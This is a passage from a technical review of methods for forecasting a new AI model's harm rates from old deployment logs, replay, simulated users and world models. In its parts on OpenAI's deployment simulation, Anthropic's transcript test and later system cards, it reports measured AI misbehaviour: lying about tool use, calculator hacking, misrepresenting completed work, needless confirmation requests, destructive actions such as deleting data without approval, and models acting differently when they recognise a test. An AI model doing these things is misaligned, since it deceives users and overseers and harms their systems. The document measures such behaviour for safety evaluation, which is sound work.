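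The resulting curve shows how harm would change if the old model helped more often. Kennedy describes such effects as more descriptive than prescriptive. A developer can use them to decide on a release only if the new model behaves like one of the policies on the curve. In the running example, going from full help 1% of the time to 10% multiplies the odds of full help by 11. A developer can sample both models on different kinds of requests and check whether the odds rise by a similar factor in each. If they rise much more for risky requests, a curve that applies the same $\delta$ to every request will understate the harm.

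### Using earlier contexts

Tamano (2025), in *DOLCE*, tries to evaluate the new policy on all requests even where overlap fails. The method calculates weights from an earlier context $x'$, such as the state of the conversation a few messages before the answer:

$$w(x',a)=\frac{\mathbb{E}[\pi(a\mid x)\mid x']}{\mathbb{E}[\pi_0(a\mid x)\mid x']}.$$

These weights then correct a set of outcome predictions, as in the doubly robust estimator. Suppose the old model never gave full help with a painkiller after the user mentioned heavy drinking. It did give full help to some users who didn't mention drinking but whose conversations had begun in the same way. The denominator is therefore positive for the whole group of users whose conversations began that way, and DOLCE uses the outcomes of those who received full help to correct the predictions for everyone in the group.

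DOLCE assumes overlap given the earlier context. It also assumes that the old policy chose its answer using only the current context, which holds automatically if that context includes the whole conversation. A more demanding assumption is that, for a given earlier context and answer, the prediction error does not depend on the current context.

Suppose full help harms 20% of the users who don't mention drinking and 40% of those who do. A judge that predicted 10% and 30% would satisfy the assumption, because it would be 10 percentage points too low for both groups. A judge that ignored drinking and predicted 10% for everyone would violate it, because it would be 30 points too low for the second group. We could measure only the 10-point error for the first group from the logs, so the corrected prediction for users who mention drinking would be 20%, half the true risk.

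In simulations with 1,000 logs, DOLCE stayed nearly unbiased as overlap worsened, unlike the other methods. But the default simulation left out the interaction between current and earlier contexts that would break the assumption about prediction errors. Tamano also applied the method to about 16,000 intensive-care stays, where DOLCE and three standard methods all gave estimates of 0.953 or 0.954. The true value was unknown, and the ordinary weights had an effective sample size of 85%, so this did not test the methods when overlap fails.

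## Running the new model on old conversations

If harm is visible in the text, a developer doesn't have to match answers at all. It can keep each logged prefix (the conversation up to and including a user's message), discard the old model's reply, have the new model write its own and grade that. The estimate is an ordinary average over $N$ prefixes:

$$\hat V=\frac1N\sum_{j=1}^{N}g(x_j,\tilde a_j),\qquad \tilde a_j\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x_j),$$

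where $g$ is 1 if the new response $\tilde a_j$ meets the definition of harm and 0 otherwise.

The old model's probabilities don't appear in this formula, so there are no weights and no overlap condition. Suppose the harm in the running example were visible in the text. Grading 10,000 new answers would then estimate the 2.4% rate with a standard error of 0.15 percentage points, compared with 0.46 for the reweighted logs. This method would work equally well if the old model had never given full help. In Landesberg and Narayan's experiment, using fresh responses to rank models also worked far better than using exact-text weights.

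Like reweighting, this method assumes that the new model will receive the same mix of prefixes as the old one. It also needs a faithful copy of the model's environment (the system prompt, tools, filters and sampling settings). Reweighting doesn't need this copy because the logged answers came from the real system.

### OpenAI's deployment simulation

Williams and colleagues call this method deployment simulation. They tested it on about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, roughly 700,000 with GPT-5.4 and 200,000 each with GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. They used only conversations from people who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models, and left out business accounts, temporary chats and conversations with attachments, so the results describe only part of ChatGPT's traffic. The new model wrote one response per prefix because simulating further turns had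 not noticeably improved the estimates in early experiments.

GPT-5 graded each response for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Eleven were types of disallowed content, such as harassment or help with violent crime. The other nine were mostly forms of deception, such as inventing a tool's output, and GPT-5 also read the model's reasoning when grading for them.

Williams and colleagues at OpenAI registered a first set of forecasts for GPT-5.4 on March 6, 2026, just before the model's release. They then improved the simulation and registered new forecasts on April 20, a day before anyone on the team looked at the production results. The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were retrospective.

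They compared the method with two alternatives. One was OpenAI's existing test, Challenging Prompts, which consists of real requests that had made earlier models misbehave and covers nine of the disallowed-content categories. The other was to assume that each rate would be the same as the previous model's.

### Predicting the direction of change

Across the three releases, a rate covered by Challenging Prompts changed by a factor of at least 1.5 in 13 cases. Simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of them (92%) and Challenging Prompts in 7 (54%). With smaller changes included, simulation was correct in 20 of 27 cases and Challenging Prompts in 16. Across all 20 categories, simulation correctly predicted the direction of 84% of the larger changes.

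The gap between 92% and 54% comes from five cases, and simulation was right in all five. Three concerned extremism, where no model had failed any of the challenging prompts, so those prompts could not predict a change in either direction. Only four of the 13 cases concerned GPT-5.4, and simulation got all four right while Challenging Prompts got two. This is good evidence that simulation can detect large changes, but it comes from few cases at one company.

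### Predicting the rates

Across 60 combinations of category and release, the logarithms of the predicted and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91. Some kinds of misbehaviour are always hundreds of times more common than others, so any forecast that reflects this will have a high correlation. In the published rates for GPT-5.4 alone, the correlation is 0.88 for the simulated forecasts and 0.87 for GPT-5.2's old rates.

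OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that its forecasts were off by a median factor of 1.5. For GPT-5.4, assuming unchanged rates would also have given a median error of about 1.5. The two methods made their errors in different categories, as this selection shows. Rates are per 100,000 responses.

| Misbehaviour | Old rate (GPT-5.2) | Simulated forecast | Actual rate (GPT-5.4) |
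|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Misrepresenting completed work | 256.0 | 281.2 | 259.1 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

Simulation predicted that lying about tools would triple. But it underestimated calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search. The actual rate was 21 times the forecast. Chance can't explain an error that large, since 200,000 responses would contain about 70 cases at the actual rate and about three at the forecast rate.

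Williams and colleagues had predicted that simulation would beat the assumption of unchanged rates, and it did not. Their test measures how surprising the actual number of cases would be if a forecast were right. For a rare behaviour with actual rate $\theta$, simulated forecast $p$ and old rate $b$, the difference in score is approximately

$$\theta\ln\frac{b}{p}+p-b,$$

and a positive value means that simulation did worse. Common behaviours have the most influence because $\theta$ multiplies the logarithm. Per 100,000 responses, simulation lost 100 points on fabricated facts and 57 on calculator hacking, but gained 97 on lying about tools. Over all 20 categories it lost by 65, with a p-value of 0.66 for the hypothesis that it would win.

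The result therefore depends heavily on a few categories. Williams and colleagues first entered GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts as 74 instead of 267.7. With that mistake, simulation appeared to do better, though not by a statistically significant margin, and correcting that one number reversed the result.

Simulation was still more accurate than the old rate in 11 of the 20 categories, but in only 3 of the 9 categories whose rates had changed by less than a factor of 1.5. It was more accurate than estimates based on Challenging Prompts in 6 of 9 categories, with a p-value of 0.047. Williams and colleagues don't treat that result as confirmation, because they corrected an error in the Challenging Prompts estimates after seeing the outcomes.

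### When soft matching would look good

When soft matching is fully relaxed, every weight is 1, which is the same as assuming that rates don't change. That estimator would have tied with simulation on median error for GPT-5.4 and beaten it on the main test, even though it uses no information about GPT-5.4.

A partly relaxed estimator can also look accurate on behaviours whose rates barely changed between models. Suppose a blend averages the old model's rate equally with the new model's exact rate. For misrepresenting completed work, it would give 257.6 per 100,000, within 1% of the actual 259.1, but for lying about tools it would give 136, about a third below the actual 206.8. A developer who tested the blend only on behaviours that had barely changed would wrongly conclude that relaxing the weights does not reduce accuracy.

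Tests of soft matching should therefore report separate results for rates that changed substantially, and should include the old rate as a baseline. Even when a rate has changed substantially, the old rate can be the more accurate estimate if the alternative is poor. For calculator hacking, the old rate was closer than simulation to the actual rate, even though the actual rate was more than three times the old one.

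### Errors from the environment and the prefixes

Two kinds of error can make a simulated forecast wrong. Write $r(X\to Y)$ for the rate when model $X$ answers prefixes from model $Y$'s deployment, and $r(X)$ for the rate when $X$ is actually deployed. Then

$$\frac{r(X\to Y)}{r(X)}=\underbrace{\frac{r(X\to Y)}{r(X\to X)}}_{\text{prefixes}}\times\underbrace{\frac{r(X\to X)}{r(X)}}_{\text{environment}}.$$

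To measure the environment error, Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.4 answer prefixes from its own deployment and compared the resulting rate with its production rate. Because the prefixes came from the right deployment, any difference beyond chance came from the simulation. The prefix error is the effect of traffic changing between releases.

The environment caused most of the largest errors. The worst prefix error was a factor of about 2.5, so the environment must account for a factor of at least 8 in the calculator hacking forecast. Williams and colleagues suspect the main cause was that they generated the responses with different software from the production system, a problem they have since fixed. A developer can measure environment error before a release by replaying the current model's own traffic, but can measure prefix error only once the new model has traffic of its own.

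More recent prefixes might reduce the prefix error. In many categories, rates varied more from week to week within one deployment than from one deployment to the next. Some of that variation may have come from changes to the system prompt, so it doesn't prove that user traffic drifted.

Environment error partly cancels if the developer simulates both models and compares the two simulations. This is how OpenAI reported its forecasts in the system card (the safety report published with a model) for GPT-5.6. The developer can then multiply the old model's known production rate by the simulated change:

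$$\hat r(X)=r(Y)\,\frac{r(X\to Y)}{r(Y\to Y)}.$$

For harassment, simulation gave 37.6 per 100,000 for the old model and 36.5 for the new one, so it predicted a fall of 3%. Applying that fall to GPT-5.2's production rate of 56.0 gives 54.4, which is much closer to the actual 63.4 than the direct forecast of 36.5.

The published figures allow the same calculation for nine categories. The adjustment lowers the median error from a factor of about 1.5 to about 1.25, compared with 1.4 when using the old rate. But it helped in only four categories, hurt in four and made no difference in one. It also works only if the simulation distorts both models' rates by the same factor, which is doubtful if only the new model uses a particular tool.

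### Simulating tools for agents

Replaying a coding agent's work is harder than replaying a chat because one task can involve hundreds of tool calls that read or change files, and the developer can't safely let an unreleased model act on live systems. Williams and colleagues therefore used another language model to simulate the tools' responses. They gave this simulator the original conversation, the codebase as it stood at the time, a database of earlier tool calls and responses, and read-only access to network services.

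The test of the simulator used about 120,000 tasks that OpenAI employees had given its coding agent, Codex. A judge saw a real ending and a simulated one and had to pick the real one. It chose wrongly 11.6% of the time with the basic simulator and 49.5% of the time when the simulator had all the extra information. Random guessing would be wrong 50% of the time. When GPT-5.4 repeated its own tasks, its rates of misbehaviour were also close to those in real use.

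The simulated responses could be wrong even though the judge didn't spot the difference. If the new model makes the same tool call as the old one, the simulator can copy the real response, and it can run some new commands in the reconstructed codebase. For other calls, it has to make up a plausible response. Williams and colleagues note that the original conversation helps less when the new model takes a very different path. So although the method has no overlap condition, it is most reliable when the two models act alike.

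Models are also less likely to recognise a replayed conversation as a test, and change their behaviour, than they are with a purpose-built test. GPT-5.2 classified 5.4% of real ChatGPT conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones as tests, compared with at least 98.9% of the examples from each group of standard evaluations.

### Later releases and other developers

OpenAI has continued to use the method, but few of its published forecasts have been checked against later production data. The *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) called the simulation experimental and warned of sometimes significant biases. By the release of GPT-5.6, OpenAI had changed the process too much to fairly check its GPT-5.5 forecasts against production. The environment errors looked smaller, though. When OpenAI replayed GPT-5.5's own traffic, the median error was a factor of 1.2 for disallowed content and 1.5 for misaligned behaviour.

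OpenAI predicted that, as a coding agent, GPT-5.6 Sol would take seriously objectionable actions, such as deleting cloud data without approval, more often than GPT-5.5. Monitoring of employees' real use then gave the prediction some support, showing increases of similar size. This was an easier test than forecasting entirely from old logs, because some of the prefixes came from an early version of GPT-5.6 Sol.

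OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) compares how GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol completed the final turn of the same 54,218 internal Codex tasks. A monitor flagged 34 of Astra's attempts and 73 of Sol's as seriously misaligned. If the flags are independent, the difference is almost four standard errors, so it is unlikely to be due to chance.

However, Astra may have had fewer serious flags partly because it recognised the test. Its reasoning showed awareness of being evaluated in 9.6% of tasks, compared with 2.8% for Sol and 0.76% in the original traffic, which came from several models. When OpenAI excluded tasks in which either model showed this awareness, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags. That is reassuring, but a model could also recognise the test without expressing it.

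Anthropic used a related method for Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. It collected internal transcripts in which a coding agent had done something destructive without permission, cut each one just before that action, and had Mythos Preview and the older Claude Opus 4.6 choose the next step. Mythos Preview was less destructive on transcripts from either model, but the size of the difference depended heavily on which model had produced them.

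Anthropic chose cases that had gone wrong, so these rates aren't forecasts for ordinary use. Even in those cases, both models took a destructive action less than half the time. A prefix that once led to harm may not do so again, even with the same model, so a developer can't reuse the old harm label for a new answer.

### Using public conversations

Outside researchers rarely have a developer's logs, so Williams and colleagues also tried WildChat, a public collection of conversations with older OpenAI models. GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 each answered 100,000 of its prefixes. The resulting estimates were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. They correctly predicted which of two models would misbehave less often 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

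Outside researchers usually can't see a model's private reasoning either. Without it, the average error for the misalignment categories rose from a factor of 2.5 to 3.1, though the difference was not statistically significant. An error of this size is small enough to detect a tenfold increase in a rate, but too large to detect a 50% increase. WildChat's conversations also came from ChatGPT models, so they may predict the behaviour of other companies' models less well.

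### When only the logs have the answer

Replay can make reweighting more precise, though it can't measure harm that is known only from what users did later. In the running example, the new model would respond to the 10,000 old requests with about 5,000 refusals, 4,000 guarded answers and 1,000 full answers. Applying the old harm rates of 0%, 1% and 20% to these counts gives an estimated harm rate of 2.4%, with a standard error of 0.41 percentage points.

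This is still a form of reweighting by response type, so it needs the same assumptions, including consistency and overlap.

Old logs are also necessary when nobody can collect the same labels again, for example because a panel of doctors has disbanded or because the labels are ratings that users gave at the time. OpenAI describes a partial solution for factual errors that users flagged in earlier models' answers. It gives the new model the same conversations and checks whether the model repeats the flagged error or makes any other. This doesn't measure how often users would flag the new model's answers, because the conversations are ones where errors were especially likely.

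An auditor who has the logs but can't run the new model can reweight them only if the developer supplies the new model's probability for each logged answer, or how often it gives each type of answer to each kind of request. The auditor needs neither if the change is a fixed rule, such as refusing every request above a certain risk score, because the auditor can apply the rule to the logged scores and see which old decisions match.

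## Conversations of several turns

So far, each case has been one request and one answer. In a longer conversation, the user's second message is a reaction to the old model's first reply. If the old model refused, the user may have rephrased the request or given up. If the new model had helped with the same request, the user might have asked a follow-up question instead, so the rest of the log may not show how the conversation would have gone with the new model.

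### Multiplying the weights

Let $x_t$ be the conversation up to and including the user's message at turn $t$, and let $a_t$ be the model's reply. If users react in the same way to the same conversation, the probabilities of their messages are equal under both models and cancel. The weight of a whole conversation of $T$ turns is then

$$W_{1:T}=\prod_{t=1}^{T}\frac{\pi(a_t\mid x_t)}{\pi_0(a_t\mid x_t)}.$$

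This weight correctly accounts for users' reactions. If the old model's first reply was a refusal, the conversation counts only to the extent that the new model would also have refused, so the user's later messages are ones the new model could have received.

The drawback is a much larger variance. If every turn has the same shares of refusals, guarded help and full help as the requests in the running example, the mean squared weight is 2.15 for one turn and about 46 for five, so 10,000 five-turn conversations have an effective sample size of about 215. With ten turns, the effective sample size is less than five. A developer would need about 215,000 five-turn conversations to match the effective sample size of 4,640 in the single-turn example.

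Turns on which the two models behave identically have a ratio of 1, so they do not reduce the effective sample size. If only two of the five turns involve a sensitive request, the effective sample size is about 2,150.

Matching by response type also requires a stronger assumption when conversations have several turns. Answers of the same type must lead to the same follow-up messages as well as the same immediate harm. If detailed guarded answers encourage users to ask for more, and the new model gives more of them than the old one did, the weighted logs will misrepresent how the new model's conversations continue.

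An analyst who knows when the harm happened can leave the turns after it out of the weight, which is called per-decision importance sampling. *Understanding the Curse of Horizon in Off-Policy Evaluation via Conditional Importance Sampling* (Liu, Bacon and Brunskill, 2019) shows that this method isn't guaranteed to have lower variance than using the product over all turns. When outcomes at several turns count towards the total, their weighted values can be correlated in a way that raises the variance of the sum.

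That problem doesn't arise if a conversation counts as harmful at most once. Let $y_t$ be 1 if the harm happens at turn $t$. The shorter weight $W_{1:t}$ is the average of the full weight over all the ways the conversation could have continued, and averaging can't raise a mean square:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}\big[W_{1:t}^2\,y_t\big]\le\mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}\big[W_{1:T}^2\,y_t\big].$$

The analyst needs only the first two ratios for harm that occurs at turn two of five. If the harm happens after the conversation ends, any turn may have contributed to it, so the analyst needs all five ratios.

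### Counting the turns that match

Si and colleagues' multi-stage weights soften the match at each stage but still multiply the results. Ye, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Stage-Aware Learning for Dynamic Treatments*, add up the matches instead. Their method gives each patient credit for the share of stages at which the treatment agreed with the rule:

$$V^{\text{SA}}(d)=\mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}\left[\frac{\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathbb{1}\{a_t=d_t\}}{\prod_{t=1}^{T}\pi_0(a_t\mid x_t)}\,y\right].$$

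A patient who followed the rule at four of five visits gets 80% of the credit for a full match. A second version replaces the equal shares of $1/T$ with importance scores $\omega_t$ that add up to 1, so a match at an important stage counts for more. A neural network estimates these scores, which are the same for every patient.

Ye and colleagues designed the method to find a good treatment rule, and its formula does not estimate the rule's value. With two possible treatments at every stage, the weights average $2^{T-1}$, which is 16 for five stages. Dividing the weights by that average gives the value of a policy that follows the new rule at one randomly chosen stage and picks either treatment with equal probability at the others. With five stages, patients who followed the rule throughout receive only a sixteenth of the total weight.

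The method assumes that the total outcome is the sum of the rewards from each stage. Earlier treatments can still affect later ones through the patient's recorded history. Ye and colleagues prove that the method finds the best rule if and only if the best treatment at each stage remains best after allowing for the chance of poor treatment later. This condition can fail when a treatment helps only if the doctor follows it up correctly.

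In simulations, the method was most useful when data were scarce and there were many stages. Ye and colleagues scaled the outcome so that the logged treatments, which were right half the time, scored about 0 and perfect treatment scored about 1. With 500 patients and ten stages, the stage-aware rule scored 0.38, compared with 0.22 for the best alternative and 0.16 for a method that required full matches. With 5,000 patients and five stages, the gap was smaller, at 0.67 compared with 0.61 for the best alternative. The simulations suited partial credit because each correct treatment added directly to the total, regardless of the other stages.

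They also searched for rules for giving dexamethasone to hospital patients with COVID-19. Among 623 intensive-care patients with five treatment decisions, the average stay was 14.9 days. The estimated stay was 5.9 days under the rule found by the version with importance scores and 9.5 days under the best alternative.

Ye and colleagues returned to self-normalised strict-match weights for those estimates. Each test set contained about 125 of the patients, and if half of them matched the rule at each decision, only about four would have matched it at all five. The analysis also included only patients who recovered, so a shorter estimated stay doesn't show whether the rule would affect deaths.

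A conversation can violate the additive assumption at its first turn. Suppose the old model's logs contain 10,000 five-turn conversations. The old model refused the first request in 99% of them and gave full help in the other 1%, while the new model always gives full help. After a refusal, users move on to harmless questions that both models answer the same way. Full help leads to harm 20% of the time and refusals never do, so the new model's true harm rate is 20%.

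The refused conversations match the new model on four of five turns, so each gets 80% of the credit for a full match. But those four turns followed a refusal the new model would not have given, so they are not evidence of what it would have done to the user. The weights average 1.8, and the self-normalised estimate is 11%. Without normalisation the estimate would be 20%, but only because the refused conversations happened to be harmless.

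Setting the first turn's importance score to 1 would correct this example, because the refused conversations would then get no credit. This is the same as strict matching on the first turn, and it requires the developer to know in advance which turn matters.

### Keeping the history fixed

Another option is to treat each turn as a separate decision and take the logged history as given. Each turn's weight is then a single ratio, however long the conversation is. *Offline Policy Evaluation of Multi-Turn LLM Health Coaching with Real Users* applies this approach to recorded decisions. Replaying logged prefixes also treats the history as given, but generates new answers.

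The estimate is the harm rate the new model would have if it took over the old model's conversations one turn at a time. It leaves out how the new model's replies in earlier turns would change the conversation. In the health-coaching pilot, the average rating fell from 4.36 in the first five turns to 4.12 from turn 15 onwards, and tool use dropped from a peak of 70% to 26%. A new coach that kept users talking longer would therefore face a different mix of turns, even with the same users.

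The fixed history can also change how the new model behaves. *CONFETTI* (2025), a benchmark for tool use in conversation, warns that a model can pick up the style of the reference answers in its context, which may inflate its scores on later turns. If the history contains several of the old model's refusals, the new model may similarly refuse more often and look safer than it would if it had written the earlier replies itself. *SimulatorArena* (2025) argues more broadly that grading single responses to a human-written history misses performance over the whole conversation.

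### Simulated users

A developer can have another language model play the user, so that the new model has its own conversations. This needs no importance weights, but the accuracy of the estimated harm rate depends on how closely the simulated user imitates real users.

*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 31 simulated users with 451 real people on 165 airline and retail customer-service tasks, with the same agent serving them all. Each simulator received a score from 0 to 100 for how closely its behaviour, task outcomes and feedback matched those of people. The best simulator scored 76.0, while separate groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with each other.

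The simulators tended to give all their information at the start. When the agent made a mistake, they tended to change course quietly, whereas real users pushed back. Agents succeeded more often with the simulators than with real users. More capable language models were not reliably better at playing users, and the four models trained specifically to play users or to behave like humans scored between 46.9 and 67.2.

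*Synthetic Users, Real Differences* (Liu, Yun and colleagues, 2026) found similar problems in ordinary chat. Seven simulators attempted the tasks from about 1,000 real conversations in 16 subject areas, including mental health. Real users wrote an average of 150 words per conversation. One simulator, trained on real chats, averaged 90, and the others averaged between 309 and 2,102. Simulated users also gave more positive feedback and revealed more about themselves.

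Simulated users can make an agent look better or worse than it is. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) compared them with people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. Tests with simulated users overestimated the agent's performance on moderately difficult retail tasks but underestimated it on hard ones. The simulated users were the poorest substitutes for speakers of African American Vernacular English and Indian English, so a simulated harm rate may be less accurate for some groups than for others.

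None of these studies measured harm rates, but the differences between simulated and real users matter for harm. A simulated user who accepts every refusal will never get a harmful answer by asking again. A simulated user who reveals a dangerous purpose in the first message gives the model a warning that a real user might have withheld.

### A world model for agents

A world model is a simulator that learns from logs how an environment responds to actions. Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Autoregressive Diffusion World Models for Off-Policy Evaluation of LLM Agents*, built one called ADWM for agents that act over many turns. It works in four steps:

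1. An encoder compresses each logged observation, such as a web page, into 64 numbers.
2. A diffusion model, which turns random noise into a prediction through many small corrections, learns to predict the next observation from the history and the agent's action.
3. An adapter converts the prediction into a form the new agent can read. The agent then chooses another action, and the cycle repeats.
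4. Another part of the model predicts the score of each simulated episode, and the estimate is the average over at least 32 episodes.

ADWM generates each observation all at once, so one wrong token can't derail the rest of it. Errors can still build up from turn to turn.

Liu, Xiong and colleagues tested it on question answering with search (HotpotQA), text-based science experiments (ScienceWorld), text-based household tasks (ALFWorld) and online shopping (WebShop). For each agent, they created five policies by replacing 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of its actions with random ones. The table shows how well the estimates ranked the five policies, then the estimated and actual scores of the unaltered agent and the fully random one.

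| Test | Rank correlation | Unaltered: estimate | Unaltered: actual | Random: estimate | Random: actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 0.90 | 0.508 | 0.165 | 0.364 | 0.065 |
| ScienceWorld | 0.82 | 0.589 | 0.141 | 0.478 | 0.016 |
| ALFWorld, earlier agent | 0.67 | 0.554 | 0.153 | 0.541 | 0.000 |
| ALFWorld, later agent | 0.80 | 0.792 | 0.250 | 0.778 | 0.000 |
| WebShop | 0.90 | 0.484 | 0.073 | 0.458 | 0.032 |

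In a further test that pooled ten policies from two HotpotQA agents, the correlation was 0.81. Ordinary importance sampling did far worse, with an average correlation of −0.61 across all six tests. Its weights applied to the exact text of each action and spanned about 16 to 30 orders of magnitude. The old agents also always chose their most likely action, so overlap was poor. The comparison is therefore weak evidence about weights based on a few kinds of decision.

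Ranking these policies is easy, since an agent usually gets worse as more of its actions become random. One standard method initially scored about 0.9 on every test because its formula automatically gave lower values as randomness rose. Liu, Xiong and colleagues corrected this, but the initial result shows that a method can rank the five policies well with almost no information about the agent.

The absolute estimates were too high for all 25 policies, by 0.48 on average and by at least about 0.3 in every case. On ScienceWorld and ALFWorld, the average error was 0.54, whereas reusing the old agents' success rates would have given 0.06.

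The training procedure probably explains much of this. Successes were rare in the logs, so Liu, Xiong and colleagues repeated successful episodes five times. For ALFWorld, they also gave successes extra weight when training the score predictor, to balance them against failures. If a predictor trained this way can't separate successes from failures, it will predict about 0.5. The estimates for the earlier ALFWorld agent were all between 0.53 and 0.56. A developer who balanced rare harms the same way would get a similarly inflated harm rate.

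ADWM also steers the simulated observations towards ones that make the new agent's later actions likely. In a real environment, the probabilities of the next web page depend only on the history and the action, not on which agent is acting. True importance weights preserve this by dividing by the old policy's probabilities, a step ADWM leaves out. Steering helped with ranking, since removing it lowered the correlation on WebShop from 0.90 to 0.30. In a harm evaluation, however, it could produce simulated users whose messages are skewed to suit the new model.

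### Harm at the fourth turn

The methods can give very different estimates when harm builds up gradually. Suppose each of 10,000 users has four requests, each riskier than the last, and moves on to the next only if the model helped with the previous one. After a refusal, users turn to harmless questions that both models answer alike. The old model helped with each risky request half the time, and the new model always helps. Only help with the fourth request can lead to harm, and it does so 16% of the time.

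The old model gave the fourth answer to 625 users, and 100 of them came to harm. The old model's overall harm rate was 1%, while the new model's true harm rate is 16%.

| Method | Estimated harm rate |
|---|---|
| Old model's rate | 1% |
| Product of weights over four turns | 16% |
| Stage-aware weights, self-normalised | 4% |
| Fixed history, new model at turn four only | 2% |
| Simulated users who always continue after being helped | 16% |
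| Simulated users who drop out 20% of the time before each new request | 8.2% |

Multiplying the per-turn weights gives each harmful log a weight of $2^4$, or 16, and recovers the true rate with a standard error of 1.6 percentage points. Stage-aware weights give substantial credit to the 9,375 conversations that ended in a refusal, because each matches the new model on three of four turns.

Fixing the history gives the right risk for users who reach the fourth request, but only 1,250 of the 10,000 users reached it with the old model, and all of them would with the new one. If the harm is visible in the text, the developer can combine the two approaches. The new model answers those 1,250 prefixes, and each prefix gets a weight of 8 for the three turns before the fourth request. The estimate is again 16%, and the standard error falls to 1.1 points.

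A modest error in the simulated users' persistence compounds over several turns. If they drop out 20% of the time at each of three points, only 51% make the fourth request. A learned predictor can instead overestimate the risk. If the developer balanced the 100 harmful logs against the 9,900 harmless ones in training, even a perfect predictor would put the risk of the fourth answer at 95%. Dividing its odds by 99 would restore the correct 16%.

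The developer can look for both kinds of error by having the simulator talk to the old model first. The simulated users above would produce a harm rate of 0.51% with the old model, about half the recorded 1%. The developer should also compare the results turn by turn, since two errors can cancel in the total. This comparison should cover, in particular, how often users continue after a refusal and how quickly their requests escalate. It should also cover how behaviour varies between users, because a small group of persistent users may account for most of the harm.

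Passing this check shows that the simulator reproduces reactions to the old model's usual answers. Its reactions to answers the old model rarely gave still depend on very few logs, as the importance weights do.

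## Rare harms and harms the old model never produced

A developer may find no harm in the logs because the harm is rare, or because the old model never gave the kind of answer that causes it. In both cases, soft-match weights produce a small estimate that looks precise, but an upper limit on the new model's harm rate is more useful.

### What zero harmful logs can rule out

Suppose a model's harm rate is $\theta$ and a developer checks $n$ independent responses. The chance that none of them is harmful is $(1-\theta)^n$. The 95% upper limit is the rate at which that chance falls to 5%:

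$$(1-\theta)^n=0.05\quad\Rightarrow\quad\theta=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{-\ln 0.05}{n}\approx\frac{3}{n}.$$

In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended the rule of three to surgeons who report operations without complications. If a model gives 10,000 responses and all are harmless, its harm rate could still be as high as 0.03%. Showing that the rate is below 0.01% requires 30,000 harmless responses in a row.

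Safety benchmarks are usually much smaller. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) calculates an upper limit on the harm rate of 0.57% after no harm in 520 prompts, and 0.14% after none in 2,100, the largest set it reviewed. A model with a harm rate of 0.1% has a 59% chance of producing no harmful responses to 520 prompts. Lowering that chance to 5% takes about 3,000 prompts. These figures assume the prompts are drawn at random from the requests that matter, which isn't true of hand-picked prompts.

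A developer who tracks many kinds of harm needs a higher limit. If the developer tracks 20 kinds and has seen no cases of any, 20 separate 95% limits would leave a considerable chance that at least one is wrong. Allowing each limit a twentieth of the 5% chance of error raises it from $3/n$ to about $6/n$. *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (2026) derives limits for the largest probability among the outcomes that have not occurred.

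Some kinds of harm won't be on the developer's list. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) gives an upper bound on the total probability of all failure modes that testers have not yet seen, and the bound stays valid whenever they stop testing. A classic estimate of that total divides the number of failure modes seen exactly once by the number of sessions. If six failure modes had appeared once each in 3,000 sessions, the estimate would be 6/3,000, or 0.2%. The sessions have to come from the new model, because old logs can only be used to estimate how much of the old model's behaviour remains unseen.

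### Zero harmful logs with unequal weights

The $3/n$ rule assumes that every response counts equally. To see what happens with importance weights, let $\mu_k$ be the expected number of harmful logs of type $k$, and $w_k$ the weight of that type. If harmful logs occur independently and are rare, the chance of seeing none is about $e^{-\sum_k\mu_k}$. Seeing none therefore rules out only totals above 3. The new model's harm rate is $\sum_k w_k\mu_k/n$, which is largest when all the undetected harm belongs to the type with the largest weight:

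$$V(\pi)\;\le\;\frac{3\,w_{\max}}{n}.$$

Suppose none of the 10,000 logs in the running example had been harmful. The upper limit on the old model's harm rate would be 0.03%, but the new model's would be 0.3%, because full answers have a weight of 10. Only 100 of the logs are full answers, so their harm rate could be as high as 3%, and they make up 10% of the new model's output, which also gives 0.3%.

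A developer could easily report a much lower limit by mistake. Dividing 3 by the effective sample size of 4,640 gives 0.065%. Clipping the weights at 5 gives 0.15%, and relaxing them until they all equal 1 gives 0.03%. If full help harmed 2% of users, the new model's harm rate would be at least 0.2%, above all three limits. There would still be a 13% chance that none of the 100 full answers in the logs had caused harm.

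The formula for zero events is a special case of Fay and Feuer's method for disease rates, from *Confidence intervals for directly standardized rates* (1997). Epidemiologists reweight age groups to compare populations, much as a developer reweights types of answer. To get the upper limit, Fay and Feuer add one imaginary case with the largest weight, then use a gamma distribution instead of a normal one.

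One of their examples shows why total counts can mislead. They estimated the rate of Down's syndrome among children born fifth or later in Michigan, adjusted to the ages of all mothers. There were 740 cases, but none among children of mothers under 20. These mothers had 11% of all births but only 327 of the 442,811 fifth-or-later births, so each of those 327 births had a weight of about 153. A single case among them would have raised the adjusted rate from 75.5 to 110.2 per 100,000.

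Two older methods gave upper limits of about 84 per 100,000, while Fay and Feuer's method gave 188. In a simulation based on these data, the older methods' limits fell below the true rate 16% and 20% of the time, instead of the intended 2.5%. Fay and Feuer's limit never fell below the true rate, so it was higher than necessary here.

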